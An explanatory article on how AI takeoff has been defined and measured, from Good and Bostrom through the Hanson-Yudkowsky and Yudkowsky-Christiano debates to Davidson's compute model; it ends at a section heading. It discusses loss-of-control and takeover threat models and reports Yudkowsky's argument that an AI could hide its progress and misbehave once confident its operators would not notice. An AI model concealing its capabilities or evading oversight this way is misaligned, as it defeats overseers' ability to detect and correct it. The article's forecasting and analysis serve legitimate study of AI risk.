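# Describing rapid AI progress: takeoff concepts and capability-based accounts of risk

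## What are the two ways of describing risk from fast AI progress?

Researchers, companies and governments describe the dangers of fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Some describe a takeoff, in which AI goes from some starting level, usually about that of a person, to a much higher one, and ask how long this will take. Others name capabilities, which are particular things an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or doing AI research, and ask what harm each one makes possible. Most authors do some of both, but the two descriptions draw attention to different facts and suggest different preparations.

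In a hypothetical case, a laboratory builds an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Eighteen months later, it has a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all of it. The takeoff description fits in one sentence: AI went from human level to superintelligence in 18 months. The capability-based description follows, with months counted from the day the laboratory reached human level.

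| Month | What the AI can do | Harm this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | Break into well-defended computer networks without human help | A small criminal group shuts down hospitals or a power grid |
| 2 | Guide someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus | A pandemic, started by people who could not have started one before |
| 9 | Run AI research projects from idea to result while people read the summaries | Developers lose track of how the next system works and what it will do |
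| 18 | Outplan the people who oversee it | People lose control of the system and cannot regain it |

The dates are made up, but the harms of attacks on critical infrastructure, AI-enabled pandemics and loss of human control all appear in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a summary of a paper by academics and laboratory scientists.

The takeoff version gives only two capability levels and the time between them. A reader can see from this that a law that takes three years to pass would come too late, but a hospital cannot tell which month to worry about, so the description doesn't help protect anything in particular. It also leaves out the break-ins in the first row of the table. These became possible six months before human level, so an official who waited for the takeoff to begin would have acted too late.

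The capability version gives the hospital its date, but it doesn't explain why the capabilities arrive when they do. An AI that runs AI research could shorten the wait for every later capability, yet the table lists it as just one row among four. A reader also can't tell what comes after month 18, or whether the author forgot a row. Neither version specifies whether one laboratory keeps the system to itself or anyone can pay to use it.

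### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, includes both levels in its title.

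Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from a starting level to a higher one. A long timeline can go with a fast takeoff, and vice versa. One forecaster might expect AGI in 2050 and superintelligence a week later, and another might expect AGI next year and superintelligence in 2070.

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the phrase broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense, the loop is already running, because AI systems write some of the code for their successors. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration that the loop might produce. GovAI describes it as years of AI progress compressed into months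 or less. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the scientists behind that description call it far from certain and list what could prevent it, including limits on computing power, tasks that resist automation and slow training runs.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the laboratory into use in the economy and society, and it can lag far behind the capability itself. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Some of that 69-year gap probably comes from how the survey worded its questions. Different framings of the same definition can shift the answers by ten to 15 years, but a shift of that size would not account for most of the gap.

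### Good's argument and Bostrom's definition

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who set it out in a paper of 1965. Good began with a definition and needed only two steps more:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
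3. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step depends on a repetition that Good did not spell out. In Ord's account, the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research and everything else. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He also predicted, in a passage Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

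Good's failed date does not refute his argument. The argument establishes that each machine could design a better one, which is a reason to expect a loop, but it does not establish how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to design. If each round brings half the improvement of the round before, the total gain never reaches twice that of the first round, and the explosion dies down. If the gains hold up but each round needs a year of training and testing, ten rounds take ten years.

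In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and called that transition the takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he says a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The invented case above takes 18 months, so it is moderate, while a takeoff of three weeks would fall between two of the ranges. Other authors divide the scale differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for instance, count a transition that takes months as fast.

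Bostrom cared about the ranges because they affect which responses are feasible. A government can found institutions and revise them over decades, but if it has only days, it can do little beyond carrying out existing plans.

He also offered a simple model of what sets the pace:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort at constant recalcitrance doubles the rate of improvement. After what Bostrom called the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the system's own work, so effort grows with intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion.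 Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

*Superintelligence 6* finds the argument unconvincing, and its main doubt is whether AI would reach the crossover quickly. It uses Google to show how weak the feedback can be at first. If Google makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A project could continue this way for a long time before its own products contributed much to its progress. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes.

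Some of these objections have held up better than others. Laboratories now report that AI does a real share of their research, so the feedback is no longer at the 1.0005 level everywhere. Kelly's point may still be right, and Olson reports that the scientists who issued the 2026 warning include similar constraints among the obstacles.

### When does AI reach human level?

Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when machines reach human level. This is a problem because AI improves unevenly. A system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a pattern termed "uneven capability" in this account.

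AI research is a current example. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research and development tasks that would take its staff days. A month earlier, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% five months before. Both reports reached the public through GovAI, and they rely on the companies' own measurements of different things. Together, they still suggest that AI systems can complete some multi-day tasks on their own, while people remain closely involved in most of the work.

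AI could be said to have reached human level at AI research if the measure is the length of the tasks it can do, but not if it must do the whole job. The choice of definition also determines how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose AI overtakes people at programming in 2026, at running experiments in 2028 and at judging which experiments are worth running in 2031, and superintelligence arrives in 2032. The takeoff took six years, four years or one, depending on which of these abilities counts as human level, even if everyone agrees on the dates. If the definition requires AI to match people at *every* task, takeoff begins only when its weakest ability catches up, by which time it may be far beyond people at everything else. Takeoff then looks very short almost by definition.

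An AI system can also cause harm while some of its abilities are still weak. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, criticizes definitions based on the form of an AI system, such as AGI, because human safety depends on whether dangerous capabilities emerge, and systems that are not fully general can have them. This seems right, and it is the strongest reason to keep a list of capabilities, whatever one thinks of takeoff. But the review does not support a clean division between takeoff terms and capability terms. It sorts 69 terms for advanced AI into four groups and puts "intelligence explosion" in the group for critical capabilities, alongside "autonomous AI research".

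### Three questions that people argue about at once

These terms have recently appeared in public documents. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI would soon improve itself without human intervention. Later that month he joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others in the paper on an intelligence explosion, and President Trump signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six technology companies, as the Associated Press reported. In *Import AI 473*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark writes of the next phase of "the AI takeoff".

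Arguments over whether to describe fast AI progress as a "takeoff" usually mix three questions: whether the term is clear, whether the speed of progress affects the danger, and which description helps people decide what to do. These questions are more independent than they may seem. A vague term can still refer to a real danger, and clarifying it may not help people decide what to do.

Even people who rely on these concepts admit that they are imprecise. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, calls the exact speed that would qualify as an explosion "fairly arbitrary" and does not give a specific definition. Sarma and colleagues find that differing definitions of AGI explain much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters, but that a good deal remains when people share both the definition and the data. Clearer definitions would therefore resolve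 only part of the disagreement. Precise definitions can also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade because ordinary computers kept overtaking it.

Whether faster progress is more dangerous is an empirical question that clearer terms will not settle. Ord gives several reasons to think it is. Faster progress may speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or public understanding, and bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that events would move faster than people designed their institutions to handle. *How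 do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall but is not unambiguously safer. The safety researcher Paul Christiano long expected a relatively gradual takeoff. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is about timelines, or how soon the danger arrives, and one can share it without expecting a fast takeoff.

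Which description is more useful depends on who is making the decision. Regulators can use capability terms to decide what to test for, though nobody can be sure of having listed every dangerous capability in advance. Broader terms such as AGI let the public debate the goals that laboratories openly pursue, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* counts this as a benefit even for people who doubt that AGI is feasible. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to prepare for a range of possible futures and to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Their two examples are AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Someone could check for both capabilities, and the second would also directly affect how fast further capabilities arrive.

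## What has "takeoff" been used to mean?

Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and he sorts takeoffs by how long that transition takes. Other authors choose different start and end points, and some use "fast" and "slow" to describe something other than duration. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and warns that the criteria for when this has happened are "generally ambiguous". *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this vocabulary developed, puts the endpoint at a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the starting level A and the much higher, riskier level B.

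These endpoints can be years apart. If developers built a superintelligence but kept it sealed in a laboratory, Bostrom's takeoff would be complete, but the takeoff AI Impacts describes would not have begun, because the system would have hardly any influence on the world.

### Five properties in one word

Carlsmith separates five ideas that writing about AI risk often runs together:

- A fast takeoff gets from A to B very quickly.
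- A discontinuous takeoff gets there much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor, possibly an AI system itself, with far more powerful AI than anyone else has.
- An intelligence explosion is explosive growth in capabilities, at least for a while, that comes from AI-driven feedback loops.
- Recursive self-improvement is one particular AI system improving itself, then using its better abilities to do so again.

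The last definition is narrower than Ord's, which also covers a company whose AI models write some of the code for its next ones.

Carlsmith calls the five "importantly distinct". He points out that a fast takeoff can still be on trend, leave no firm far ahead and not depend on feedback loops. Bostrom's idea of a hardware overhang shows how a takeoff can be fast without a loop. Suppose data centres already hold far more computing power than the best AI software can use. If someone then writes software that can use all of it, capabilities shoot up, though no AI has helped to build a better AI. There can also be a loop without a fast takeoff, if the loop fizzles out well short of B.

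Continuity is the hardest of these properties to define, because whether progress departs from the trend depends on which trend one chooses. Someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century's progress would have badly underestimated the next century's. But an economist who sees history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, could say that the Industrial Revolution continued the pattern and that a later AI revolution would too.

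A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. People had called this kind of scenario "slow takeoff", which Davidson considered a misnomer.

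Carlsmith's list leaves out economic effects, but other authors define takeoff entirely by them. The researcher Tobias Baumann proposed measuring takeoff by how quickly the share of world economic activity due to autonomous AI systems rises, so he doesn't have to decide when AI reaches human level. He also allowed for measures of time other than calendar time, such as "economic time", which passes faster when the economy grows faster. Some people go further and use "no takeoff" for a future in which economic growth never becomes very fast, even if someone builds a superintelligence and so completes a takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

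The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows over the same period. Slow diffusion of AI can keep impact takeoff slow even when capabilities takeoff is fast.

The cause of a takeoff is also a matter of degree. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that technology has long fed back into its own improvement, so possible futures don't divide cleanly into those with a feedback loop and those without one. They range from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with almost no outside help. Most of what AI companies do today lies in between.

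### Hanson and Yudkowsky: one project or many?

The first long dispute about takeoff was largely about whether AI capability would be concentrated in one project. Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's entry on the exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky defended a scenario nicknamed "foom", in which one project builds a system that can improve itself, the system soon outstrips the world's ability to control it, and nobody else has an AI that could hold it in check.

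Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he pictured many people improving many technologies, each building on the last, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Industrialization did not happen at any single moment.

People often class Hanson under "slow takeoff" because of this, but he thought machine intelligence could make the whole economy double within months, when it now takes about 25 years. Yudkowsky allowed anything from a few hours to a few years for takeoff, depending on where one starts counting. At the long end of that range, Hanson's economy could double several times before Yudkowsky's AI had finished taking off. They disagreed about whether one project would get far ahead of the others, which the words "fast" and "slow" don't describe.

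Yudkowsky later treated concentration as a separate question. His technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) covers "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions" in a different section from those on how much improvement a given effort produces.

His main reason for expecting speed was the feedback loop. In the same report he disagreed with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace, with transistor density doubling about every 18 months, even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the minds designing the chips ran a million times faster than human ones. Such minds would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so there is no reason they should still need 18 months for the next doubling. Taken literally, the speedup would cut the wait to about 47 seconds, though Astral Codex Ten cautions,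 much as Kelly did, that other inputs would limit progress long before it got that fast.

The argument shows that a trend produced by human researchers might not continue if AI does the research instead. It doesn't show that one project would do all the improving, because a thousand firms could each use fast-thinking AI. Hanson expected the first human-like AI to come from scanning and copying human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. This doesn't count against his view of concentration, which could be true of any kind of AI.

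### Christiano's output test

In 2018 Paul Christiano defined "slow takeoff" in a way that can be checked against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

World output now grows by a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano claimed that the world would spend some years in the intermediate phase, already growing far faster than it ever has, before output doubled in a single year.

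The word "complete" means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts. Without this requirement, every takeoff could be called slow, because if output doubles in 2040, for example, it has also at least doubled over 2037–2040, provided it was not shrinking beforehand. The definition doesn't cover the possibility that world output never doubles in a single year.

Christiano's test concerns the order in which two rates of growth appear. It does not measure when human-level AI arrives, how long the passage to superintelligence takes or how many firms take part. He chose it because he thought the real disagreement was about what happens before anyone has very powerful AI. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then. People who expected a fast takeoff imagined a world that looked much like 2018, except that someone was about to gain an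 overwhelming advantage.

He starts from the common observation in engineering that before anyone can build an impressive machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one, which is usually still quite useful. If so, the AI that transforms the economy should have predecessors that transform it a little less. Astral Codex Ten supports this with the history of British output, which rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and with individual technologies, such as ships and computers, which improved in small steps.

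### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage and then argued with him directly, in an exchange published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, with no intermediate phase. If the AI then took apart the solar system within days, and someone insisted on counting this as the first one-year doubling of output, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

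He accepted that every powerful AI would have predecessors, but denied that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, added fairly little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in how well machines played.

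Some of his argument doesn't depend on sudden progress. An AI that can drive a car doesn't raise output until regulators allow it on the road, and an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time when approval and manufacture take months. An AI could also conceal its progress. If it expects its operators to notice 5% of what it does, it has reason to behave well, but if it is sure they will notice nothing, it can misbehave, so a slight improvement in its ability to hide would completely change its behaviour.

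Smooth progress at one stage doesn't guarantee smooth progress at the next. Research effort might grow steadily while capability jumps, or capability might grow steadily while the effect on the world jumps. So it matters a lot which of the three someone means by "continuous" progress. Yudkowsky could concede to Christiano that the underlying technology will improve smoothly and still expect takeoff to count as "fast" by the output test.

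He did not grant it, however, and the two men argued about chimpanzees. Human brains differ modestly from chimpanzee brains in size and design, but only humans build nuclear reactors. To Yudkowsky, this suggested that a small improvement can push a mind past a threshold, after which it becomes good at nearly everything. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains in those abilities went unrealized until they arose by chance. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions overnight. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems and will take easy gains as soon as they see them, so fewer should remain.

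Yudkowsky replied that the example is still evidence about minds, whatever evolution was aiming at. A small amount of new design turned an ape into an animal that could master a huge range of new fields, so such designs exist. That seems right, but it only shows that a jump is possible, and Christiano just needed to show that companies would probably find many useful systems on the way. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight.

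Christiano applied the same reasoning to the feedback loop. He argued that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and that its contribution will already speed up progress. He agreed that the loop would lead to runaway growth but denied that this growth has to begin with a jump.

The two positions were closer than their labels suggest. Christiano was the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, but he still gave a fast one a probability of about one in three.

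### One path, several names

An invented example shows how the definitions can differ when applied to the same events. A firm builds human-level AI in January 2029, and superintelligence follows in July 2030. Capabilities improve without sudden jumps, and several firms stay within a few months of one another throughout. World output doubles over the four years from the end of 2030 to the end of 2034, then doubles again in 2035, the first time it has doubled within a single year.

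| Property | What happens on this path | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, in Bostrom's ranges | Human level to superintelligence takes 18 months | Moderate |
| Economic effect, by Christiano's test | The four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling starts | Slow |
| Continuity | Capabilities improve without sudden jumps | Continuous |
| Concentration | Several firms stay close together | Distributed |
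| Cause | The example doesn't say what drove the progress | Unknown |

Each label can change while the others stay the same. If superintelligence had arrived a week after human-level AI and the economy had behaved exactly as before, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition but still slow by Christiano's. If instead output had doubled during 2031 with no four-year doubling beforehand, it would be fast by Christiano's definition but still moderate by Bostrom's. Determining whether this was an intelligence explosion requires evidence from inside the firms, because neither the dates nor the output figures show whether AI did the research.

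The path also shows that a takeoff can count as slow by Christiano's test without matching his reason for proposing it. He thought that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built the most powerful AI. Here the four-year doubling doesn't begin until superintelligence has existed for several months. The path is slow by the test, but it fits the picture he was arguing against, in which the economy looks fairly ordinary when superintelligence arrives. To match his own picture, the four-year doubling would have to run from, say, mid-2026 to mid-2030. Someone who says "slow in Christiano's sense" may therefore mean either of two quite different histories.

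### The complaint about "slow takeoff"

In the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) complained that people used "slow" to mean "smooth", although a smooth takeoff might finish sooner than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps with AI research from an early stage and each gain speeds up the next, whereas in a sharp one nobody makes serious use of AI for AI research until near the end. Raemon guessed, without much confidence, that a smooth takeoff would be faster on average.

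It is unclear whether a smooth takeoff would be faster. One reader replied to the post that early gains might be too small to speed up research much, in which case it would take longer. Raemon's complaint still applies, because the name shouldn't imply that a smooth takeoff is slower when it may not be.

Christiano had made a similar-sounding claim, that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. This is true if the date is held fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, a slow takeoff means AI is already transforming the economy in the mid-2030s, while a fast one means little happens until 2040. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the date of superintelligence is not fixed and depends on how AI improves. In the comparison he preferred, a fast takeoff might peak in 2035, while a slow one begins just before that and is still climbing in 2040.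 Both comparisons are coherent, but they rest on different assumptions about timing, and Christiano's claim is true only in the first.

Raemon worried most that officials just becoming interested in AI might hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that they had decades before anything happened. Raemon cites no official who made this mistake, and one critic doubted that anyone outside the forum cared what its members called things. Still, the risk of confusing readers is easy to demonstrate, since Raemon opens the post by describing a takeoff that lasts longer and then equates this with long timelines. Several commenters pointed out that the two are separate.

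The discussion produced several replacements, and each of them loses something.

Raemon's own suggested terms were *smooth* and *sharp*, which describe the shape of progress well but not how long it takes. One commenter imagined that ordinary scaling, meaning more computing power and no new ideas, leads to superintelligence. If the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, a company might need only a year to get from one to the other. That takeoff would be perfectly smooth and very short. It might also be decades away, if computing power on that scale takes decades to build.

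The longer history of *soft* and *hard* adds to the confusion. In the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, a hard takeoff meant one project racing ahead of the rest of the world. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, as it stood at the end of 2024, treats soft and hard as equivalent to slow and fast, and describes a soft takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades. Switching from "slow" to "soft" would leave much of the problem in place.

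The terms *long-duration* and *short-duration* emphasize time, which some participants care about most. Raemon objected that people would not put up with so many syllables. The obvious abbreviations, "long takeoff" and "short takeoff", sound too much like "long timelines" and "short timelines", which mean something different.

A commenter distinguished *economic* from *"atomic" takeoff* to capture what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. An economic takeoff is very rapid growth. An atomic takeoff is an AI doing something physically drastic, such as releasing an engineered virus or destroying every computer chip it doesn't control. On this reading, both men expected an atomic takeoff eventually but disagreed about whether an economic one would come first. This distinction comes closest to stating a real disagreement, but it doesn't cover how long AI would take to go from human level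 to superintelligence.

One commenter objected to every pair of opposites on the list because a choice between two words conveys only one bit of information and people define the words differently. "Slow takeoff" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. People also disagree about when takeoff starts, for example when AI makes AI research twice as fast or ten times as fast. The commenter preferred to name a start and an end and state the time between them. One interval he found useful runs from when senior officials realize what is coming to when AI systems could take over the world. That interval matters much more than Bostrom's for planning government action. Another participant suggested putting the unit in the name, as in "months-long takeoff".

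Raemon replied that the words don't have to be binary. Takeoffs can be faster or slower, and smoother or sharper, and people can compare them on each scale. This answers part of the objection, since "faster than Davidson's three years" is more informative than "fast". But forecasters still need to agree on when a takeoff starts and ends. If one counts from the first useful AI research assistant and another from full human level, they can agree that takeoff A is slower than takeoff B only by accident. Length and smoothness also need separate scales, and the confusion over "slow" began because people used the word for both.

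### Bad labels or a bad concept?

One way to test whether a dispute about takeoff is merely verbal is to restate it without the word. In Hanson's case, much of the apparent dispute over speed disappears. He has said that the economy could double within months, so it makes little sense to call him a believer in slow change, and the remaining disagreement is about how far ahead one project could get. Yudkowsky and Christiano, however, still disagree about whether world output will double over four years before any AI is able to seize control of the world. Better labels would have saved them some time but wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

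The concept has a weakness that new labels can't fix. It groups several properties together because one theory links them. In Yudkowsky's original scenario, a feedback loop inside one project makes progress fast, the speed leaves competitors behind, and the takeoff is over before the economy has time to react. "Fast" can stand for all of these properties if that theory is right. But if it is wrong, they can occur in almost any combination, as they do in the invented path above, and "fast" no longer implies anything about concentration or economic effect. Using "fast" to mean all of them therefore assumes that the theory is right, which is one of the main questions in dispute.

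The properties are still not wholly independent. If a takeoff lasts three days, a four-year doubling cannot happen within it, and a rival who is three months behind will find it hard to catch up. So a forecaster who learns that one property holds should often change her mind about the others. She can only do that if she has first distinguished the properties and uses the same start and end of the takeoff for each.

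The basic idea of a transition from one level of AI to a much higher one is still reasonably sound. Carlsmith's A and B are vague, but anyone can replace them with particular levels and then ask five questions about the transition: how long it took, whether it followed earlier trends, who was ahead, what it did to the economy and what drove it. It is a mistake to use "slow" or "fast" as the answer to all five.

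## Can the speed of a takeoff be measured?

To predict how long a takeoff will last, a forecaster has to choose a start and an end, decide which inputs drive AI from one to the other, and pick an output that measures its progress. Researchers have made these choices in different ways, and their estimates differ partly because they are timing different things.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model was an early and detailed attempt to measure takeoff speed. It measures the time between AI being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them, whether or not employers have adopted it. The model weights tasks by how much employers spend on them, so a task with $1 billion in annual spending counts a thousand times as much as one with $1 million.

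The main input is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Davidson assumed that AI needs more effective compute to do all tasks than to do 20% of them, and his central guess was 10,000 times as much. The length of the takeoff depends on how fast companies can achieve that increase.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. Together these make effective compute grow roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would take four years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. Davidson's model gives about three years, with growth speeding up during the takeoff as companies spend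 AI's rising earnings on more chips and AI takes over more of the research that improves chips and software.

Much of the uncertainty is about the size of the gap. When Davidson wrote, nobody had seen an AI that could do everything, so he had to infer the gap from indirect evidence. With steady tenfold growth each year, a hundredfold gap would take two years to cross and a millionfold gap would take six. The output is also hard to observe, because someone would have to list the economy's cognitive tasks, price them and test AI on each one.

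### Milestones inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaces the percentage of tasks with a series of milestones. The *AI Futures Model*, by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, starts with an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Later milestones include, in order, an AI that could also replace the company's researchers, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence. The model gives a date for each milestone, so a reader can calculate a takeoff speed between any two.

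The main inputs are computing power and the research labour of people and AI systems. The model treats coding separately from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The distinction matters because a company with unlimited free programmers would still have a limited number of chips for experiments, and an AI that chose experiments badly would waste much of their capacity. The time between the automated coder and the automated researcher therefore depends a lot on how quickly AI acquires research taste, and there is much less data on that than on coding.

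The early milestones are fairly easy to recognise, at least from inside the company, but the last one, superintelligence, is harder. The group's definition requires it to exceed the best people by twice as much as the best people exceed the median professional. "Twice as much" requires a scale, and Ord uses chess to show how much the choice of scale can matter. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in strength.

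Suppose the best player beats the median one at odds of ten to one. If a program leads the best player by twice that gap in Elo, it beats him at odds of 100 to one. If the gap is instead measured in strength, where the odds are the ratio of the two players' strengths, the program only needs to win at 2.8 to one. Both programs are "twice as far ahead", but the second could arrive years earlier. Any measure of general intelligence has the same problem, because nobody has agreed on a scale.

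### Why not use economic output?

Christiano's test used world output, which avoids this problem because it has a unit and statisticians already measure it. Kokotajlo objected to this measure in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that people preparing for AI should care most about the point of no return, after which they can do little to change the outcome, and that this point may come before AI has much effect on output.

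This could happen if a company kept its best AI for its own research. The AI would improve its successors without producing anything for sale, so economic growth could still be about 3% a year when one of those successors became able to seize control of the company's computers. Cunningham and colleagues give a related reason to expect a delay. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the feedback loop to speed up.

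Kokotajlo's objection doesn't refute Christiano's forecast. If weaker AI transforms the economy first, as Christiano expected, economic output will give years of warning. But a forecaster who relies on that warning assumes that Christiano is right. She would also have to wait, because nobody can confirm a complete four-year doubling until the four years are over. Technical progress, the measure that the researcher Ajeya Cotra prefers, should show a change sooner.

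Economic output is a poor way to time a takeoff that might happen mostly inside a few companies, though it is still a good measure of how much AI has changed ordinary life.

### The mathematics of the loop

Other researchers have tried to work out whether the feedback loop would speed up at all. A common approach starts with a single number for the quality of AI software, A, which measures how much a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. Research raises A at a rate that depends on how much research labour there is, E, and on how hard further improvement has become:

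rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

As long as people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E, and writing c for a constant, gives

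rate of improvement in A = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, the growth rate falls toward zero as the software improves.

Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead. Both versions of r pass 1 when λ equals β, but their values can otherwise differ.

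GovAI cites estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests that a fully automated loop would speed up. But in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1, so the data for those two is consistent with both an explosion and a fizzle. The widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

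### Ten times faster in 17 months

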